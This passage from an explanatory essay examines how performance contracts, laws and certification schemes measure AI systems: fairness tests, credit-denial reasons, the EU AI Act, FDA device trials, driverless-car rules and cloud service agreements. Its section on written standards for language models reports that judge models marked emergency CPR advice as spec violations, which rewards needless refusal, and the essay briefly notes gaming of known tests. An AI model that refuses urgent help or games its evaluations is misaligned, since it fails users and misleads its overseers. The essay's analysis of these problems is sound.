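where Ŷₐ is the prediction she gets as a member of group a, and Ŷ_b is the prediction she would have got as a member of group b. A tester can't find Ŷ_b just by changing the entry for race on her application, because her race may also have affected her schooling, neighbourhood and income. The tester needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how these things influence one another.

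Suppose a lender bases its score on income, and people in group a earn less. If discrimination lowered their incomes, an applicant from group a would have earned more as a member of group b, and the score fails. If incomes are lower only because more of group a happens to live in a poor region, the score may pass. The same income data can fit both explanations, and nobody can observe what the applicant would have earned as a member of the other group. A contract can name one causal model as a domain assumption so that anyone can calculate the result, but people who reject that model will have no reason to accept the result.

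### Construct validity

Even a simple error rate can measure the wrong thing. Social scientists call something they can't observe directly, such as poverty or job performance, a "construct", and they measure it through things they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply this idea to machine learning and argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

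Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give examples from hiring software, which may measure job performance by a sales representative's number of sales or a tutor's average rating from clients. Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to check such a measure. Applied to the tutors, they include the following:

- Content validity: do the ratings cover everything that matters, including how much pupils learn?
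- Convergent validity: do they agree with other measures of good teaching, such as improvements in exam results?
- Discriminant validity: do they also reflect things they shouldn't, such as the tutor's sex?
- Consequential validity: what happens to teaching once the company starts hiring by ratings?

Tools that predict reoffending usually learn from arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate group A as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can also pass a test of calibration within each group, because its scores match the arrest rates. A larger sample would not reveal the problem, because it reduces only random error.

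The hospital's contract uses a better measure, because histology comes close to measuring what the hospital wants to know. Pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline lesions, but they are looking for the disease itself.

### Reasons for a decision

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let lenders simply tell applicants that their score was too low. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why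 a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

Some of this is easy to measure, such as whether the applicant hears the decision within 30 days of completing her application. It is harder to establish whether the reasons are correct. For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts at least two ways of choosing them. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different answers:

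| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 40 | 2 | 50 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Repayment history | 52 | 60 | 8 | 70 | 18 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list length of residence and repayment history under one method, and repayment history and income under the other. Either letter would comply, but the two would lead the applicant to try different things before reapplying.

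A points system has a separate score for each factor, but a neural network usually doesn't, so the lender has to rely on a post-hoc explanation. Black-box testing can catch some of the errors in these explanations. If a denial letter lists length of residence, a tester can resubmit the application with a longer residence and see whether the score improves. A contract could therefore limit the share of letters with false reasons to, say, 5%. But an applicant who receives a false reason doesn't get what she is legally entitled to, and accurate letters to other people don't make up for that.

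According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular in May 2025 about giving reasons for credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the CFPB's withdrawals that month did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations. A later rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that unintentionally disadvantaged a group. Cooley lists no change to the duty to give reasons. The regulation therefore still requires an explanation, but no longer includes a protection that statisticians could test by comparing approval rates.

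### Why reasons might matter in themselves

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to reasons on informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes, most of all in institutions that hold power over them and that they can't avoid. Her example of someone denied this ability is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without ever being told the charge. Suppose 99% of the people such a court convicted were guilty. The court would meet a strict error limit, but the innocent 1% would still have no way to defend themselves.

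Vredenburgh argues that individuals need explanations even if audits can detect unfair systems without providing any, and cites the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the EEOC. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known that it mattered. To contest a decision, they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

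Vredenburgh thinks that a high-level description of the rules is usually enough, without a full account of how a model works. She gives the example of an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Anyone who knows that rule can see the mistake, because someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was out of work and entitled to benefits.

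On this view, a lender may use a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. That makes the right much easier to satisfy, but the approximation may be wrong for a particular applicant. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to say why their rules are appropriate. Tests can provide evidence for this justification, but someone has to write it and other people have to judge it.

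Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people usually have no such right. The right seems less important for the melanoma model, because a patient doesn't plan her life around the rule for flagging moles and a biopsy can show whether the model was correct. She mainly needs the correct diagnosis, whereas a rejected borrower needs to know what to change.

### Contesting a decision, and respect

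Wang and colleagues call a decision contestable if the person affected gets an explanation, can see the data about her and details of the model, and has an accessible way to get errors reviewed and corrected. None of the eight systems they examined, including COMPAS, seemed to them to offer enough of this. Mistakes in criminal records have led COMPAS to produce wrong scores, but defendants can't challenge the information it uses. In the Netherlands, an automated system contributed to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents, and the prime minister and cabinet eventually resigned.

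A contract can set a deadline for appeals and require that a person read each one. The share of appeals that succeed is a less useful measure. If only 2% succeed, the original decisions may be very good, or the reviewers may be deferring to the software.

Reviewers may also need explanations. Strandburg notes that a court can enforce a blood alcohol limit for drivers without knowing why that limit was chosen, but a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know the basis for the recommendation to decide sensibly whether to follow it. A hospital that asks dermatologists to overrule the model when necessary puts them in a similar position to the judge, although they can examine the lesion themselves.

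Respect for persons is even harder to measure. If a hospital's software texts patients their diagnoses, every diagnosis could be correct and arrive within a day, but a woman who learns from her phone that she has melanoma may reasonably feel that the hospital has treated her badly. Surveys can record how patients feel, but a patient the hospital has deceived may report that she is satisfied. Treating 99 patients courteously also does not make up for humiliating one.

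Contracts can still protect respect indirectly by prohibiting particular acts. The hospital could require that patients always hear about a cancer from a clinician, and treat every exception as a breach. Such rules are measurable, but they cover only the forms of disrespect that someone thought to list.

### Whether to make the prediction at all

A performance contract normally assumes that the prediction should be made at all. Wang and colleagues question this assumption for predictive optimisation, their term for institutions using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Risk scores for bail and hiring are examples. The melanoma model is not, because it looks for a disease the patient already has.

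The researchers checked their eight systems against seven objections, including poor proxies and a lack of ways to contest decisions, and found at least partial evidence that every objection applied to every system. The evidence is uneven, and for Velogica, a life insurance tool, it consists entirely of studies of similar applications or the researchers' own analysis. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until developers show otherwise.

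One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A hospital model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. This was true only because hospitals were more likely to put those patients in intensive care, where they received better treatment. Learning this pattern would make the model more accurate on past records, but a hospital that gave asthma patients less care because of their low predicted risk could kill some of them.

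A contract can address this problem by measuring the outcomes of decisions instead of the accuracy of predictions. For example, a court that wants fewer defendants to miss their hearings could send reminders to a randomly chosen group and compare their attendance with that of the others. It might find that reminders work well enough to make a risk score unnecessary. Such trials can be slow, since a lender may have to wait years to learn who repays.

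Much of the case against predictive optimisation is compatible with performance contracts. Wang and colleagues argue mainly that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise, and a contract could test those promises. It would also place the burden of proof on the developer, as Wang and colleagues want.

Other parts of their argument do not depend on performance. They imagine a US state that abolishes the minimum driving age and gives licences to people who pass both a driving test and a computerised risk assessment. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. The safety gains soon disappear, but even if the state met both targets, it might refuse a careful driver a licence because people in her neighbourhood have more accidents. We can't tell from the accident rate whether a state may treat her that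 way.

### Vagueness, and how far better definitions can help

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what "safe" means, because the word is vague. They compare it to the old puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, which grain turns the heap into something else? They describe three philosophical answers and the approach to AI that goes with each:

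- A precise boundary exists, but people don't know where it is. Engineers who think this way try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour.
- The world contains no such boundary, and human values are too varied for any single scheme. People who hold this view often defend the right to refuse a system altogether.
- The boundary depends on how a community uses the word. This view fits well with technical standards and tools for measuring bias.

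Dobbe and colleagues think each approach is incomplete. They want the people a system affects to help decide what counts as safe, and to be able to object once the system is in use.

Vagueness alone is a weak objection to performance contracts. Nobody knows the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous, but speed limits are still useful. The hospital could defend a 4% or 6% limit about as well as 5%, and it benefits from choosing one. The objection is stronger when values conflict. A lower miss rate usually means more unnecessary biopsies, so any pair of limits on misses and false alarms implies a view about how many extra biopsies are acceptable to find one more melanoma. If only the hospital and vendor negotiate the contract, they make that choice for patients without asking them. It would help to set a date for reviewing the limits and give patients a way to object.

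Shen proposes to address such difficulties by working harder on definitions. Differential privacy shows what such work can achieve, and tests that change an application to check the lender's stated reasons suggest that it could go further. But better definitions can't resolve every disagreement, because two people may understand exactly what a value of d implies for a mother with a gap in her employment and still disagree about what d should be.

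Shen's proof that black-box access is sufficient covers only trust in a model, which Shen separates from trust in the people who use it. A country may trust that another country's nuclear weapons work as advertised without trusting how that country will use them. The duties to give reasons, hear appeals and treat people with respect fall on the hospital or lender, so the proof does not show that testing the model is enough to establish that the hospital or lender has met them.

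### Written standards for language models

Companies that develop language models have written long documents about how their models should behave. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They divided the documents into 118 statements and used a language model to write test prompts, keeping 20 per statement. Models then judged whether each response complied. When a company's model judged its own answers against that company's document, the compliance rate was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Newer models have since replaced all 16.

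The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so these scores don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. As a performance contract, the test has measures but lacks realistic operating conditions. The average also gives a preachy refusal the same weight as dangerous advice.

The judges sometimes enforced the wording of a statement at the expense of its purpose. One OpenAI statement required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked the responses as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the statement as well as the judges. This is a failure of construct validity, because a model could have scored higher by being less helpful in an emergency.

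Some standards are impossible to follow completely. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and used a language model to look for conflicts between rules of equal authority. The language model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. For example, one rule forbids a model from changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. If a user asks the model to add comments to a program that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code, it has to break one of the rules. On that request, no model could satisfy a contract that required full compliance with both.

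Xie and colleagues left the rules in ordinary English because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They report that OpenAI now publishes its own prompts for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can show whether a model complies, but not whether the behaviour the Spec requires is right.

Ahmed and colleagues scored Anthropic's models against a list of principles from 2023. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company announced a replacement that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Reasons may help a model respond well in unanticipated situations, such as when a user asks for CPR instructions but a rule forbids detailed advice. But they make compliance harder to score, because a tester has to judge whether a response serves those reasons, and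 competent testers may disagree. The firm rules are easier to turn into a performance contract, since a developer can promise a limit on how often its model breaks them.

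## What do laws and certification schemes require in numbers?

Companies that develop language models write their own standards for how those models should behave, and can change them. A company that sells medical software or a driverless car also has to satisfy a regulator. Some regulators specify a test down to the instrument readings. Others require only that a system be accurate or safe enough, and leave the company to define what that means and argue that its system meets the definition.

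| Rules | Who chooses the metric? | Who sets the threshold? | Who tests? | What happens after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The manufacturer, subject to review | The manufacturer, subject to review | The manufacturer, in a trial | The manufacturer reports harm and can make updates that the regulator agreed to in advance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | The provider | Usually the provider alone | The provider monitors, and national authorities can impose fines |
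| UN rules on automated driving | Mostly the manufacturer | The manufacturer, by reference to a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer, whose evidence an authority or its own government then assesses | The manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports incidents |
| US vehicle safety standards | The regulator | The regulator | The manufacturer, with spot checks by the regulator | The regulator can order a recall |

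### A medical device with targets fixed in advance

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

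The trial behind this decision had all the parts of a performance contract. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device. At ten primary care sites, the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed retinas and received four hours of training, because the company intended the device for practices without specialists.

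The company fixed its targets before the trial. The system had to find at least 85% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the others. Graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin determined the correct answers from wider photographs and cross-sectional scans that the software was not given.

The analysis covered 819 people. The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%), so it met both targets. It referred 238 people, 65 of whom did not have the disease. The other 581 were told to come back in a year, including 25 who had the disease.

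A further 33 people had a diagnosis from the reading centre but no result from the software, mostly because of poor photographs. Neither rate includes them. A system could therefore look very accurate by rejecting every difficult photograph, so the trial also reported how often the software gave a result, which was 96.1% of the time. The hospital buying a melanoma model would want this third measure in its contract too.

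The trial gave less certainty about the 85% target than the hospital demands about its 5% limit. After correcting for the extra high-risk patients they recruited, Abràmoff and colleagues put the sensitivity at 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the target. The system would have needed to find about 177 of the 198 cases to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity was above 85%.

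The FDA had a reason to accept some uncertainty. It noted at the time that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so many of the patients IDx-DR screened would otherwise have had no examination. It also limited the device's use to exclude people who have had laser treatment or surgery on their eyes, or who have symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

US device law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA decides what that means for each new kind of product. The law itself contains no figure such as 85%. A number was possible for IDx-DR because it looks for one disease in one kind of patient, and a reading centre can establish who has the disease.

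### Updates and supervision after approval

The company froze the software before the trial, which kept the results valid but would have prevented later improvements. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks the changes might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

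For example, the vendor of the melanoma model might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera. The plan could allow the update only if the new version misses at most nine of 311 melanomas that were not used to develop either version, and flags no more harmless lesions than the current version. A change outside the plan, such as extending the model to children, would normally need a new review. In effect, the FDA approves both the current version and a contract that future versions must meet.

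Monitoring is less exact. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but someone has to notice them first. If IDx-DR wrongly clears a person, they may not lose sight for years, and then nobody might connect the loss with the screening. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how manufacturers should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline.

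Utah is trying a more gradual form of approval for software that prescribes drugs. In a pilot that began in October 2026, physicians' review of the AI's prescriptions becomes less strict in stages. In a hypothetical example, physicians might have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review the decisions for the next 400 patients afterwards, and then check only a weekly sample.

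Milestones like these count patients rather than errors, but the zero-failure formula can be used to calculate what error rate they could rule out. If physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the state could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the AI's prescriptions overall were unsuitable. After 500 with no errors, the figure would be 0.6%. That is useful evidence about common mistakes, but if one patient in 1,000 suffered a severe reaction, the first 500 would still have about a 61% chance of including no such case. A state could limit the damage from rare errors by restricting the AI to a short list of low-risk drugs, such as skin creams.

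The early stages also have an advantage over an ordinary trial, because the physicians who measure the error rate can stop the errors from reaching patients. The accuracy of the measurement depends on their attention, however, and a physician who approves dozens of sensible prescriptions in a row may start to approve them without much thought.

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The strictest accuracy requirements in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software used in education and law enforcement as well as products that already need an outside safety assessment. Article 15 requires these systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of melanoma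 detection to examine what a developer has to decide to comply.

The European Commission explains "accuracy" in the EU AI Act as a system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for, rather than the share of correct answers, which is what the word means in machine learning. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must choose suitable metrics, justify them, and report expected performance both overall and for relevant groups of people.

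Article 9 comes closer to a performance contract. It requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A vendor therefore can't choose its limit after seeing the test results, but it can choose a lenient one in advance. For a melanoma model, a limit of 20% missed cases would satisfy the requirement to have a threshold, and any dispute would be about whether 20% was appropriate.

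New York City's Local Law 144 also requires measurements but sets no pass mark. The AI Act is stricter in that an authority can find a system in breach of the law if it considers the provider's threshold too lenient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million. Most providers assess their own systems, although a medical device such as the melanoma model would also need approval from an independent body.

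The lack of a number follows from how the EU regulates products in general. Its laws state the result a product must achieve, and technical standards fill in the details, so lawmakers don't have to amend the law whenever the technology changes. Companies can prove compliance without following the standards, but following an officially recognised standard is easier because authorities then presume that the product complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

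The standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2, was still a draft at the start of 2026. It is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it is unlikely to set thresholds, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general standard shouldn't set numerical limits, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define families of tests, and separate profiles to set the numbers for each sector. A profile for clinical software could specify a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a given disease prevalence, while one for railways could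 use the same tests with different limits.

Bisconti and Galisai also explain why the evidence has to come largely from tests. For many AI systems, nobody can explain the mechanism in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety. Tests are also hard to repeat, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input. They therefore propose that laboratories check whether the measured properties stay stable, instead of expecting identical outputs. Two laboratories could get different answers for a few photographs and still agree that the miss rate is below 5%.

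The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed the law's high-risk requirements, citing the delay to these standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the requirements apply, providers will have to monitor their systems in use. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by September 2027, including a template that providers don't have to follow.

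Two other provisions could further weaken the accuracy requirement for the melanoma model. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where existing product law, such as medical device law, already gives equivalent protection. And if a vendor lawfully sells its first unit before August 2028, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives the vendor a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when an update would find more melanomas. The Act treats systems intended for public authorities separately.

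### Four choices behind one number

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that a provider must make before calling a model accurate enough. Each involves a judgement about which harms matter, even though it looks technical.

The provider must first choose a metric. One example is a skin cancer app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy". If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time. Plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary examination equally. The provider could instead count each missed melanoma as, say, 50 unnecessary examinations, but it would then have to defend trading a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

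Next it has to decide how to balance several metrics. Developers of melanoma models often combine precision (the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas) and sensitivity into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

A larger β gives more weight to sensitivity. Suppose model A finds 95% of melanomas with a precision of 10%, and model B finds 60% with a precision of 30%. With β = 1, the most common setting, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.40, even though B misses four melanomas in ten. B still scores higher with β = 2, and A scores higher only when β is above about 3.3. A doctor could hardly guess this from the value of β, which is a good reason to report sensitivity and precision separately. But separate figures need separate thresholds, and setting those again means trading misses against false alarms.

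The third choice is how to measure the metrics. Many patients have several moles. If a patient's photographs are split between the training and test data, the test may overstate how well the model will do on new patients, because the model was trained on images of the same person's skin. Putting all of a patient's photographs in the same set avoids this, but makes it harder to give the test set the right mixture of lesions. The provider must also decide which characteristics to balance, such as age, sex, ethnicity and type of camera, because it rarely has enough data to balance every combination.

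Finally, the provider sets the threshold. Human performance is an obvious benchmark, but that could mean the average dermatologist or the best one. The right threshold also depends on the model's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a family doctor to notice a suspicious mole. A model that replaced the yearly examinations would have to outperform the dermatologists, but one that only helped the family doctors could be useful at a lower standard.

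They conclude that uniform metrics or thresholds cannot work across all the high-risk uses in the Act. Their conclusion is convincing for a law that covers exam scoring and melanoma detection in the same article. It doesn't rule out a number for a single use in a stated role, and the FDA's decision on IDx-DR shows that a regulator can review such a number. Levy and Perl's proposal that a public authority should supply the missing numbers is therefore more plausible for one use at a time than for the Act as a whole. A public body would still face the same four choices, but it would have to make them openly instead of leaving them to each vendor.

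### As safe as a competent and careful driver

The international rules for automated driving also leave out most of the numbers, even though they cover a single use. In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, and each country has to bring it into its own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US.

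Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

The regulation's central requirement is that a system be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", but it doesn't specify how many crashes such a driver has. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the comparison. They could use statistics on real drivers or a description of how a careful driver behaves, with no presumption that either approach is better.

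Whether a car passes could depend on the definition. Suppose human drivers in a city have four crashes per million miles, and drunk, tired or speeding drivers cause a quarter of those crashes but drive only a small share of the miles. Careful drivers then have about three crashes per million miles. A system with 3.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

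The rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the record of the March 2026 meeting where the co-chair explained this. The amendments before the final vote in June kept this approach. They were mostly editorial, but they also changed details of data recording and of what a car does when it can't continue driving.

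The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation as taking a "safety assurance" approach. The safety case that the draft requires consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect them. For a driverless taxi, one part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car gives way to pedestrians crossing lit city streets at night, at speeds up to 30 mph.
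- **Evidence:** a million simulated crossings, 500 track tests with dummies, and records of night driving on public roads.
- **Argument:** the simulator predicted the car's stopping distance accurately in the track tests, and the simulated pedestrians cover the range of clothing, speeds and angles in the city's crash records.

An assessor can challenge any of the three. For example, the crash records may include too few people in wheelchairs to show whether the car recognises them. A performance contract can supply part of the evidence, but it rests on what Zave and Jackson call domain assumptions, and the manufacturer has to justify these in the safety case's argument.

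The European Union gives a similar reason in its rules on automated vehicles. It requires documentation from the manufacturer in addition to performance requirements and tests because the systems are so complex. Track tests can cover only a limited number of situations, and Kalra and Paddock's calculations showed that proving a low death rate before release would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

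The weakness of a safety case is that the company with the most to gain from approval usually writes it, and a poor argument is easier to overlook than a failed test if nobody reads it critically. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and had missed the danger that caused the fire.

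Monitoring after release is meant to catch errors in the safety case. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, and they can track near-crashes, which are more common than crashes and so provide evidence sooner. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises research that the European Commission presented in October on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Driverless cars may crash in different ways, so this measure would need testing on their crashes.

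In September, the UK pointed out that the adopted text of Regulation No. 185 sets some requirements without a way to assess them, and provides for assessing some things it does not require.

### Why US vehicle standards need numbers

US vehicle safety standards take the opposite approach. The standard for electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, specifies a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel in a set pattern while the car travels at 50 mph. One second after the steering ends, the car may be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20%. Anyone with the right equipment can run the test, and it makes no difference how the manufacturer's software works.

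U.S. law requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". In 1972, a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and similar protection because it described the crash-test dummy too loosely. Two dummies could fit the description and still give different readings, so a manufacturer could not be sure whether its car complied.

The law requires objective terms because no US authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they must be able to tell from the standard alone whether they have complied. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some vehicles to test and can order recalls. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority examines the safety case before sale, so the rules can leave more to judgement.

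The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers, criticised the draft global regulation in comments to NHTSA. It objected that nobody can currently quantify "a competent and careful human driver". It also called the rule that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, because sensors can become blocked and other road users can behave unpredictably. It supported adopting the regulation but asked for measurable tests in defined scenarios in place of these requirements.

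The manufacturers benefit from lighter rules, and many of their other comments ask for less paperwork and reporting. But they are right that a company can't know when it has done enough if a requirement doesn't define a comparison. Their alternative also has a weakness, because a manufacturer that knows the exact test can design for it, as the diesel emissions scandal showed.

NHTSA has not yet turned the global regulation into a binding US standard. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on possible conflicts with existing US standards and noted that a country that can't adopt a global regulation must explain why. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management. The public comment period is due to close in July 2027.

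Newer "end-to-end" driving systems, which use one AI model for the whole task, may make safety cases harder to write. Many older designs have separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route, and a manufacturer can argue for the safety of each part. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group that end-to-end systems raise concerns because people can see little of how they reach decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed that the group consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

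## What do service-level guarantees promise, and who pays when they fail?

A regulator decides whether a vendor may sell a system, but the contract of sale mostly determines what a buyer gets if the system later works badly. Suppliers of online services have for decades put numerical promises into such contracts, known as service-level agreements. These promises usually cover whether the service responds, and rarely whether its answers are right.

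### The parts of a service-level agreement

Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in a handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. An indicator is a measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. An objective is a target for the indicator, such as 99.5%. An agreement adds a consequence for missing the target, usually a rebate or penalty. An agreement also normally lists exclusions, and it needs a measurement window because 99.5% over an hour is a different promise from 99.5% over a year.

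All of these parts appear in Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026, which covers businesses that send requests to the company's Gemini models. For most models, Google promises 99.5% uptime in each calendar month. The remaining 0.5% is the error budget, the amount of failure a supplier can use up before it breaches the agreement. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 216 minutes, or 3.6 hours. Beyond that, the customer can claim a credit:

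| Uptime in the month | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit, as a share of the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% or more | Up to 3.6 hours | None |
| 99.0% to 99.5% | 3.6 to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% to 99.0% | 7.2 to 36 hours | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 50% |

Suppose the service fails for five hours in a month when the customer's bill is $2,000. Uptime for the month is 99.3%, so the customer qualifies for a $200 credit on a future bill. To receive it, the customer must ask within 30 days and send log files that show the outage. The credit is the only remedy, even if the outage cost the customer $50,000.

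How much the agreement promises depends heavily on its definition of downtime. Google counts a period as downtime only if more than 5% of valid requests end in a server error for at least five minutes in a row. In theory, a service could fail for four minutes, work for one, and repeat this all month, and its recorded uptime would be 100% even though it was down 80% of the time. More likely, a service could return server errors for one request in 25 all month and also have a perfect record. The agreement also excludes other failures, including those that Google could not reasonably control and those that the customer's own software caused.

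When a service calculates uptime from server errors, wrong answers don't reduce it. A melanoma model that promptly returned "benign" for every photograph would have 100% uptime.

### What AI providers promise

The large providers' other guarantees also don't cover correctness. Google promises a minimum speed to customers who reserve capacity on certain Gemini 2.5 models. It judges each five-minute interval by the median request, so nearly half the requests could be much slower without Google breaching the guarantee. Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* covers models that customers build themselves and run on Google's machines, which is how a small vendor might host a melanoma model. It promises 99.5% uptime if the model runs on at least two machines.

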